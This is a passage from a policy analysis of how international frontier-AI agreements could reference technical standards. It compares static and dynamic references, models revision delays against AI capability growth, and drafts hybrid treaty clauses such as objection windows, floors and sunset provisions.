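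Most other states are also outside these bodies, but those with no frontier developer give up little today by accepting strict rules for companies elsewhere. Some governments want such rules, and Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September 2026. Other states may expect to have their own developers while the treaty is in force. They would have the same complaint Brazil had in the regional jet dispute, that a small club could keep rewriting a rule for everyone else.

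The United Nations has a wider membership, so China and Brazil might well find a UN text easier to accept. The UN's scientific panel on AI has released its own principles and standards, according to the think tank CEPA, which says the many competing efforts have so far produced "a cacophony rather than solutions". A UN text would also need tests precise enough for a laboratory to run, and most of the people who know how to write them work for the developers and the institutes.

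## What does each choice cost when AI capabilities move quickly?

Any text that an AI agreement cites will eventually go out of date. Suppose a new generation of models has a dangerous ability that the cited edition doesn't cover. Under a static reference, developers have no new duty until three things have happened, so the delay is a sum:

delay = time to notice the problem + time to revise the standard + time to update the treaty

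A dynamic reference saves only the time it takes to update the treaty. The standards committee still has to learn about a new AI capability and agree on how to respond.

### How long does each step take?

There is no good estimate of how long it takes to notice a problem. The time depends on who tests the models and whether developers report what they find. The calculations below assume six months, which may be optimistic.

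The usual figures for revising a standard, 18 to 36 months, come from the development tracks that ISO used to offer. On the shortest track, the committee had eight months to produce the draft for the main national vote. ISO abolished the tracks in October 2026, leaving only the 36-month limit.

That limit covers only the work up to the approval stage. Circulating the final draft, voting on it and publishing it can take another 24 weeks, so a project that uses the full limit takes almost three and a half years, or four and a half with the 12-month extension. ISO/IEC also pause the time limit while laboratories try out a draft test method and compare results. A new test for dangerous capabilities would probably need such trials.

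Voting accounts for little of this time. With the minimum eight-week comment period, commenting, both votes and publication take about 32 weeks. Writing and reaching agreement take up the rest. A united committee could therefore finish in well under 18 months, but shorter ballots would do little to speed up a divided one.

Revisions to standards can also take longer than planned. In November 2023 an ISO committee began revising ISO 7372, a directory of data elements for trade documents, on a 24-month schedule. By February the project leader thought 24 months was too short. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records that the committee extended the project to 36 months and moved the publication target to November 2026. This is only one project, but a similar delay would likely matter more for an AI standard, because frontier models change far faster than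 trade documents.

The choices differ most in how long it takes to update the treaty. IMO explains that under the older method, which required states to accept each amendment explicitly, amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force. If 25 ratifications bring a treaty into force and 150 states eventually join, a two-thirds rule requires 100 of them to accept any amendment.

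IMO's founding convention still works this way. Amendments adopted in November 1993 entered into force nine years later, in November 2002, according to *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*, an entry in the maritime law database i-law. Another set dates from December 2021, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* still listed it as not in force in July 2026. These amendments concern IMO's governing council, so states may have felt less urgency than they would about a safety rule.

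Tacit acceptance is much faster. Among the SOLAS amendments that i-law lists, those adopted in May 2016 took about 43 months to enter into force and those adopted in May 2018 took about 19. Both sets took effect on 1 January 2020 because IMO normally groups amendments into a four-year cycle. The anti-doping convention's procedure takes about three months.

With six months to notice a problem and 36 to revise the standard, the totals in months are:

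| How the parties update the treaty | Static reference | Dynamic reference | Share of the delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance, as for the Prohibited List (3 months) | 45 | 42 | 7% |
| Tacit acceptance, fast SOLAS case (19 months) | 61 | 42 | 31% |
| Tacit acceptance, slow SOLAS case (43 months) | 85 | 42 | 51% |
| Explicit acceptance, IMO's 1993 case (108 months) | 150 | 42 | 72% |

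A dynamic reference would save more than eight years if states had to accept each change explicitly, but only three months under the anti-doping procedure. If the committee revised the standard in 18 months, every total would fall by 18 months, but the savings would stay the same. The parties could also overlap the steps. For example, they could start tacit acceptance when the final draft appears, since ISO and IEC allow no technical changes after that.

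### How far could AI move in that time?

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long skilled people need for it. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

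At that rate, the time horizon would grow 32-fold (five doublings) during an 18-month revision and 1,024-fold (ten doublings) during a 36-month one. The longest horizon METR reported for public models was 27 hours, so ten doublings would extend it to almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's full-time work. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has tested a model on tasks nearly that long.

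The recent past is a safer guide. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, though the later figure was measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. A committee that spent those 20 months revising a standard would have started with one-hour models in mind, and the horizon would have reached up to 27 hours by the time it published.

The multiples are sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, an error of up to 10% either way could put the 32-fold increase anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold, and the 1,000-fold increase anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

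Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to study how the time humans take on a task relates to its difficulty for AI. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

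The time horizon measures capability rather than risk, so the fact that a model can write software for 32 times as long does not mean that it is 32 times as likely to help someone make a pathogen.

AI may also help committees work faster, though probably more with drafting than with designing tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Better models may change that, but national bodies would still have 12 weeks to vote.

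### How a static reference fails

A static reference can fail even if every developer complies with it. Suppose the referenced edition tests models on hacking tasks that take an expert up to 20 hours, when the best model has a horizon of one hour. After five doublings the horizon is 32 hours, and new models solve most of the tasks. The test can no longer distinguish a worrying model from a much more dangerous one, but a developer that runs it still complies with the treaty.

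When a new edition does appear, the old one becomes hard to use. ISO withdraws the old text, and certifiers stop auditing against it. This happened with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, whose 2022 edition replaced the one from 2013. The timetable came from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), through which the bodies that supervise certifiers recognise each other's work. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) set these dates:

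| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | ISO publishes the new edition |
| 30 April 2023 | Accreditation bodies must be ready to assess certifiers against it |
| 31 October 2023 | Accreditation bodies must have moved existing certifiers to it |
| 30 April 2024 | Certifiers may issue new and renewed certificates only for the 2022 edition |
| 31 October 2025 | All remaining certificates for the 2013 edition expire or are withdrawn |

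Certifiers passed this on to their clients. NSAI, Ireland's national certifier, warned in its *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy* that old certificates would expire after 31 October 2025. In Ireland, the old certificates carried the year 2017 because that was the date of the European version.

If a treaty had required companies to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001:2013, a new company could not have got one after April 2024, and by November 2025 every company would have been in breach. A treaty that required companies only to follow the 2013 text would have avoided this, but its inspectors could no longer have relied on accredited audits.

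The revision behind this was fairly small. IAF wrote that the impact on certified organisations "need not be significant", and auditors needed as little as half a day extra to check the change. The main difference was a new list of security controls. ISO had planned to introduce it as an amendment, but it limits the number of separate changes to an edition and had already published two corrections to the 2013 one, so it had to issue a new edition. Certifiers can therefore stop certifying against the edition named in a static reference because of a publishing rule, even if the substance has hardly changed.

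A second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would probably bring a similar transition, though not necessarily one of 36 months.

Dynamic references have trouble with such transitions too. If a treaty had required the latest edition of ISO/IEC 27001, companies would have had to meet the 2022 text as soon as it appeared, before certifiers were accredited to audit against it. Companies could have followed the new text but would have struggled to prove that they had. A grace period would solve this, but it would also restore some of the delay that the dynamic reference was meant to remove.

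### How a dynamic reference fails

A revision can weaken a duty by changing a single word. If "shall test each model before release" became "should test each model before release", developers who skipped the test would no longer breach the standard, or a treaty that dynamically references it. ISO and IEC require a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting to approve a revision that expands a standard's scope, but they set no such extra condition for one that relaxes its requirements. The usual votes on the drafts still apply, so a weaker text needs broad support. But national bodies may vote for it for good reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as making the standard usable for small firms.

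A revision can also widen a duty, sometimes without much notice. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 replaced "outsourced processes" with "externally provided process, products or services". IAF attributes this to ISO's shared template for management system standards and treats most of the template changes as editorial, but on its face the new phrase covers more. If a treaty followed a standard with this wording, an AI developer's duty to control outsourced work might expand to cover the datasets it buys and the computing services it rents.

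Companies have an interest in such wording, and some can afford to influence it. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Under a dynamic reference, that wording may already bind the parties by the time they notice the influence.

Governments bound by the committee's text may also try to block revisions they dislike, and they might not need to win a vote to do it. If two participating national bodies disagree with how the committee's leaders want to take a draft forward, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. If the meeting fails to agree, another draft follows. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before its time limit. Opponents could therefore stop a revision by prolonging the disagreement for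 30 months, or longer if the committee gets an extension, and the old edition would remain the latest one.

The committee's chair can still declare consensus despite such resistance, and its leaders decide case by case which opponents represent an important interest. These powers attract little attention while a standard is voluntary. If the standard were binding on the United States and China, both governments would care a great deal about who chaired the committee.

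Even a good revision makes results harder to compare over time. The new control list for ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 entries instead of 114. Eleven are new, 24 combine older controls and 58 are updated. Suppose a company had 100 of the 114 controls in place before the change and 85 of the 93 afterwards. Its score would rise from 88% to 91%, but nobody could tell from those figures whether its security had improved.

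Under a dynamic reference, measurements made under different editions of a standard may not be comparable. This could be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because the parties will want to know whether developers are getting safer and whether rivals are keeping their promises. During a transition, one developer might also report under the old edition while another uses the new one. A static reference keeps the measurements comparable, but they become less useful if they no longer capture the main danger.

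### Does fast technology favour a dynamic reference?

The common argument that faster-moving technology strengthens the case for a dynamic reference holds only if the standards body is faster than the treaty process. ISO/IEC seem to support the argument when they warn regulators that dated references can become obsolete, but the parties do not always have to wait for a revised standard. They could write a new rule themselves and adopt it through the treaty's own procedure. The dynamic reference is then faster only if the committee can revise its standard in less time than the parties need to write the rule and bring it into force.

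The first version of the EU's code of practice took about ten months to draft. If treaty parties could match that, they would need about 13 months in all under the anti-doping procedure, compared with 18 to 36 for an ISO revision. At the pace of the fast SOLAS case, they would need 29 months, which is within ISO's range. With explicit acceptance, they could need almost ten years, much longer than ISO.

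These comparisons somewhat favour the treaty. The EU code was backed by one authority, whereas rival governments would have to agree on every important word. If they took two years to write the rule, even the anti-doping procedure would be little or no faster than ISO. On the other hand, ISO may need more than 36 months for a hard subject. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took about 41 months from the request to its official listing, and it did not have to set limits on dangerous capabilities.

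The other assumption, that states can trust the revisions, conflicts with the need for speed. ISO and IEC have a quicker kind of document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification. Its only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot, and approval takes a simple majority of the participating members voting. Committees can also use this route to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already written, so they could adopt an industry group's test within months. But the route lacks the two-thirds and one-quarter rules that protect states against a standard many of them oppose, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that the faster routes increase the risk of corporate capture.

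A treaty that followed "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001" would not include such a specification, because the specification would be a separate document. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a broader clause that included them could leave developers with two current texts and no way to tell which one bound them. After at most six years, the committee must also convert each specification into another kind of document or let it lapse.

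The case for a dynamic reference is strongest where states must accept every treaty change explicitly and a revision is unlikely to change anyone's duties much, as with a standard on file formats for incident reports. It is much weaker for limits on dangerous capabilities. Those limits may need to change fastest, but a bad revision to them would do the most harm.

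## Which drafting techniques lie between freezing and following?

Drafters of AI agreements have mostly avoided choosing between static and dynamic reference by citing no technical standards. Their texts still contain definitions and limits that can go out of date, so drafters need other ways to update them.

### How AI agreements keep their technical content current

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It cites no technical standard. Its drafters closely copied the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system into the text, so a later OECD revision would not change the treaty. The convention requires each party to have measures for finding and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government choose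 the method. Little in the treaty can therefore go out of date, which matters because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, sets stricter obligations for electronic invoicing than for AI. The parties must base their rules on electronic invoicing on international standards where these exist. This is a general reference with no date, so it covers future texts. On AI, the parties promise only to try to take internationally recognised principles or guidelines into account, and the AI article names no standard. The three governments accepted future texts as binding for invoicing, where a bad revision would do little harm, but stayed free to set their own rules on AI.

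Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI contain more details that can go out of date. Most of those that Scholefield and colleagues review set a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, so the limits need revising. One proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise them, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months.

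The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set the limit, revise it and decide how to calculate it. The treaty's provisions cite no standard. The paper mentions SC 42 only as one possible source of standards, and concludes that standards may have to be set outside the established bodies to save time. The provisions also contain no rule for resolving a disagreement between American and Chinese institutes over the limit.

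*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much more detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Its articles on training, chips, research and verification cite no outside standard. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip but states that chip's speed, so the unit would stay the same if Nvidia changed the product.

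The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the same limit three years from now would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger today. A frozen limit would therefore allow more capable models every year, which is partly why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

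If waiting would create a security risk, the head of a technical body can change the limits at once, for example by halving the main limit in response to a new training method. Developers must obey immediately, but the old limit returns after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves the change. The council's only members at first are the United States and China, and either can block approval. Each member also has a general veto over the technical body, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a member could use it during the 30 days.

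Real diplomacy is much less advanced. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions a technical standard. The two governments also planned to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). To do that, they would at least have to agree on which version of a test each side had used.

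### If the parties do nothing, the old edition stays

An agreement that cites a standard can combine freezing and following in at least six ways. They differ most in what happens if ISO and IEC publish a new edition and the parties do nothing. Two of them, an annex and an official list, keep the old edition until the parties decide otherwise.

The drafters can put a dated reference in an annex and let the parties change it by tacit acceptance:

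> Each developer's AI management system shall conform to the edition named in Annex 1. The Conference of the Parties may amend Annex 1 by a two-thirds vote. After six months, the amendment binds every party that did not object within the first three.

The anti-doping convention and SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, work roughly this way. The weak point is that the six months start only after a government has proposed the amendment and the Conference has voted for it. A party that objects also keeps the old edition.

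The parties can also keep a list outside the treaty:

> Each developer's AI management system shall conform to an edition on the approved list. The Conference of the Parties may add or remove an edition by a two-thirds vote, with effect after six months.

The clause works like the EU's list of harmonised standards, except that it makes the listed standard compulsory. A listing decision binds even the states that voted against it, so the same list applies to all parties. Those states may see this as a defect, and an American court might treat the decision as a political commitment, as one did in the methyl bromide case.

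The words "an edition" also let developers choose an old edition if the Conference adds a stricter one and forgets to remove the old one. Each listing of a new edition should therefore set an end date for the previous one.

### If the parties do nothing, the new edition applies

An objection window reverses the default:

> Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A later edition replaces it six months after publication, unless a third of the parties object within three months.

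This is a dynamic reference with a way to block revisions. Nobody has to propose a change, so a busy or divided Conference can't delay a good revision by failing to act, but a bad revision could take effect because nobody notices the problem. Three months is enough time to read a dozen pages of requirements, but a small ministry may have nobody who can tell what a deleted sentence used to achieve.

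The number of objections needed is also a political choice. With 60 parties, 20 would have to object to block an edition. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, could not do so together, but 20 states with no frontier developer could. SOLAS deals with a similar problem by counting merchant tonnage as well as states. An AI treaty could count each party's share of the world's AI chips, but the governments with the most to lose from stricter rules would then find it easiest to stop them. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and give both countries a veto, because they think no AI agreement can work without them.

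A floor lets new editions in only if they are no weaker:

> Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A later edition replaces the 2023 edition six months after the Technical Panel finds that the later edition protects the public at least as well.

The parties can then accept future editions knowing that protection should not fall below the 2023 level. The floor does not help a government that worries a revision will add an expensive requirement, because such a requirement usually passes the test.

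It can also be hard to tell whether a new edition is weaker. ISO and IEC try to state requirements in terms of performance where they can, which makes some revisions easy to compare. If one edition requires a gas cylinder to withstand 300 bar and the next requires 350, the second is stricter. But ISO/IEC 42001 mostly requires companies to carry out tasks. A new edition might require twice as many internal audits but no longer require companies to explain which controls they leave out, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the public had gained or lost.

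### If the parties do nothing, the reference expires

A sunset clause ends a dated reference unless the parties renew it:

> Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 until 31 December 2032. Before then, the Conference of the Parties may, by a two-thirds vote, renew this duty for three years or name a later edition to apply from 1 January 2033.

The clause forces governments to reconsider the standard, even if they have other priorities. Scher and colleagues use the same mechanism over a much shorter period, letting an emergency limit lapse after 30 days.

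Expiry helps whoever wants no rule. Opponents can block renewal with just over a third of the votes, and under a consensus rule a single state could block it. Companies might also put off expensive work in 2032 in the hope that the duty will disappear. The drafters could add a fallback, such as keeping the old edition in force for two more years if the vote fails. This makes the clause safer but reduces the pressure to decide.

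### Putting the duty in the treaty itself

The remaining technique makes the choice of edition matter less:

> Each developer shall keep the risks from its models within the limits in Annex 2. The parties shall presume that a developer conforming to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 has an adequate management system for this purpose, until evidence shows otherwise.

Here the parties write the duty themselves, and following the standard is one accepted way to meet part of it. If ISO and IEC withdrew the standard, developers would still have to respect the limits.

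The presumption covers only the management system. If it covered the limits too, a certificate could protect a company whose model had exceeded them. Even the narrower presumption can stay in force after it stops being useful. And when a company chooses another method, 60 national regulators may disagree about whether it is good enough. The drafters can keep the presumption current by combining it with another technique, such as an annex or an objection window.

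### One revision that strengthens a control and one that deletes it

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 includes a control on planning how to tell users about incidents. Suppose ISO and IEC publish a second edition on 1 January 2031 that either requires the company to warn users within 72 hours or deletes the control.

The treaty has 60 parties, and its Conference meets every 1 July. One party, home to a leading developer, opposes the 72-hour rule and would welcome the control's removal, while the other 59 want the stricter version. The Technical Panel takes three months to reach a finding.

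| Type of clause | New edition adds the 72-hour rule | New edition deletes the control |
|---|---|---|
| Static reference | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 |
| Dynamic reference | The new edition binds all 60 from 1 January 2031 | The new edition binds all 60 from 1 January 2031, without the control |
| Annex with tacit acceptance | The new edition binds 59 from 1 January 2032; the 2023 edition still binds the home state | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 |
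| Approved list | The new edition binds all 60 from 1 January 2032, if the Conference also removes the old one | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 |
| Objection window | The new edition binds all 60 from 1 July 2031 | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 if at least 20 object by 1 April 2031; otherwise the control disappears on 1 July |
| Floor | The new edition binds all 60 from 1 October 2031 | The 2023 edition still binds all 60 |
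| Expiry | The 2023 edition binds all 60 until the end of 2032, then the new one does if the Conference names it | The 2023 edition binds all 60 until the end of 2032, then for three more years if the Conference renews it; otherwise no edition binds anyone |
| Duty in the treaty | The duty binds all 60 throughout; the 2023 edition still earns the presumption, so nobody has to adopt the 72-hour rule | The duty binds all 60 throughout; a developer that follows only the new edition loses the presumption |

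Under the annex, 59 of the 60 parties accept the stricter edition, but the one that stays out is home to a leading developer, so that company can carry on as before. The list, the window and the floor all bind the home state against its will, and a government that foresees this may refuse to join the treaty.

If a revision deletes a control, the annex, the list and the floor preserve it even if no government notices the change. The objection window preserves it only if 20 governments notice and object in time. An expiring reference gives the parties almost two years to respond, but they still have to win a vote to keep the control.

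If the treaty keeps the 2023 edition, it will eventually rely on a standard that certifiers no longer audit against. The 59 states could avoid this by accepting the new edition and writing the deleted control into the treaty's annex in their own words. Developers could then get a current certificate, and a separate check would cover the deleted control.

The table also overstates the effect the two revisions would have. Companies can already leave out a listed control if they justify it, so deleting this one would only remove the need to explain its absence. Adding the 72-hour rule would affect only companies that keep the control. Parties that want users to get a warning within 72 hours should put the rule in the treaty.

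### A mixed design

A treaty doesn't have to treat all technical content in the same way. It could follow later editions for terminology and management processes, fix the date of every test method, and keep capability thresholds and duties to stop in the treaty text or in an annex that only the parties can change. The core of it might read:

> 1. Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A later edition replaces it six months after publication, unless a third of the parties object within three months.
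> 2. Each developer shall test its models by the methods and editions named in Annex 1.
> 3. A developer whose model exceeds a limit in Annex 2 shall stop training and deploying it until the parties' inspectors confirm that the model is within the limit.
> 4. Only the parties may amend Annexes 1 and 2.

Management processes are the easiest part of a standard to follow automatically. Developers need certificates that auditors still issue, and a change in how a company runs its internal audits is unlikely to decide whether it may release a dangerous model. Most terminology can also be followed automatically, but if the treaty takes its definition of "AI system" or "developer" from a standard, a revision could change which companies the treaty covers. The parties should write their own definitions of the terms that set the treaty's scope, as the Council of Europe did, and leave the vocabulary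 that auditors use to the standard.

References to test methods need fixed dates because how strict a threshold is depends on the test. Suppose Annex 2 requires developers to stop if a model solves more than 50 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test. A model solves 60, so its developer has to stop. The standards committee then publishes a new edition that swaps 30 of the tasks the model solved for harder ones, of which it solves ten. Its score falls to 40, and the developer may continue, although the model has not changed and no government has agreed to raise the limit. The parties can prevent this by changing the test and the threshold in the same decision.

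The parties keep control of the thresholds because a limit that stops a company from training its best model could cost billions of dollars and affect national security. Governments are unlikely to leave that decision to a committee where other members can outvote their standards bodies. A domestic court would also probably accept the duty more readily if it were in a text that the government had approved.

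An obvious objection is that this design updates the least dangerous content fastest. Office procedures could change within six months, while changing thresholds might take years because rival governments would have to agree. The parties could reduce the delay by borrowing the 30-day emergency power from Scher and colleagues' draft, perhaps allowing its use only to tighten limits. That works well for compute, where only one number has to change, but less well for a new biological danger, because someone has to design a test before the parties can set a limit on its score.

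A schedule could also lower a compute limit automatically, so that better algorithms don't loosen it while governments negotiate. The limit might fall by two-thirds each year, matching Scher and colleagues' estimate of how quickly algorithms improve, unless the parties voted to hold it. But a limit that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft currently requires no approval for that amount of training. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would ban harmless work, so the parties would need to set a point at which the reductions stop.

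It may also be hard to sort content into the three groups. One standard can contain definitions, management duties and a test, but the drafters would have to assign each whole document to a single group because a new edition can renumber its clauses. The groups can also become inconsistent, for example if the newest management standard requires a test that conflicts with the older test in Annex 1. The treaty should provide that the annex prevails.

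### Who decides that an edition is no weaker?

The mixed design could use a floor in place of the objection window in its first paragraph. This would protect the parties from a weaker edition that they failed to notice, but somebody would have to compare the texts. None of the candidates is ideal:

- The Conference of the Parties has the most authority, but governments may vote according to how the edition affects their own companies.
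- A panel of independent experts would understand the text better. The parties would then be delegating to the panel as well as to the standards committee, and would have to agree on who appoints its members.
- Each party could decide for itself, which protects its independence but would soon produce different answers.
- A tribunal could settle disputes, though probably long after developers needed to know which edition applied.

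A panel looks like the most workable choice if its task is narrow. It could compare the editions requirement by requirement and report every deletion and every "shall" that had become "should". Developers would follow the new edition at once but also keep meeting each reported requirement until the Conference agreed to drop it, so the panel would never have to judge whether more audits make up for a missing explanation. But developers would have to work from both the new standard and a growing supplement of old rules, some of which the committee may have removed for good reasons.

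### What if parties end up on different editions?

Individual objections protect a state's consent, but they leave parties bound by different editions of the standard. Suppose the home state keeps the 2023 edition and its neighbour adopts the one with the 72-hour rule. A company that serves users in both countries can usually follow the stricter edition everywhere. One that operates only in the home state can ignore the new rule and save money, so other companies have a reason to move there. Regulators would also receive incident reports prepared under different rules and might refuse to recognise each other's certificates.

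The parties could limit the damage from objections by making them all temporary. An objecting state might get two extra years, after which it would have to accept the new edition or ask the Conference for an exemption. During those two years, it would have to recognise certificates issued under the new edition. This is a reasonable compromise for management processes, where companies can tolerate two sets of paperwork for a while.

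Allowing individual objections would be much more dangerous for thresholds. If one state's developers have to stop at a score of 50 and a rival's may continue to 70, the first state is holding back its own companies and would probably not do so for long. The parties could rule out individual objections to Annex 2, so that a threshold changes for everyone on the same day or for nobody. But if each major AI power had to agree to the change, any one of them could keep an outdated limit in force for all.
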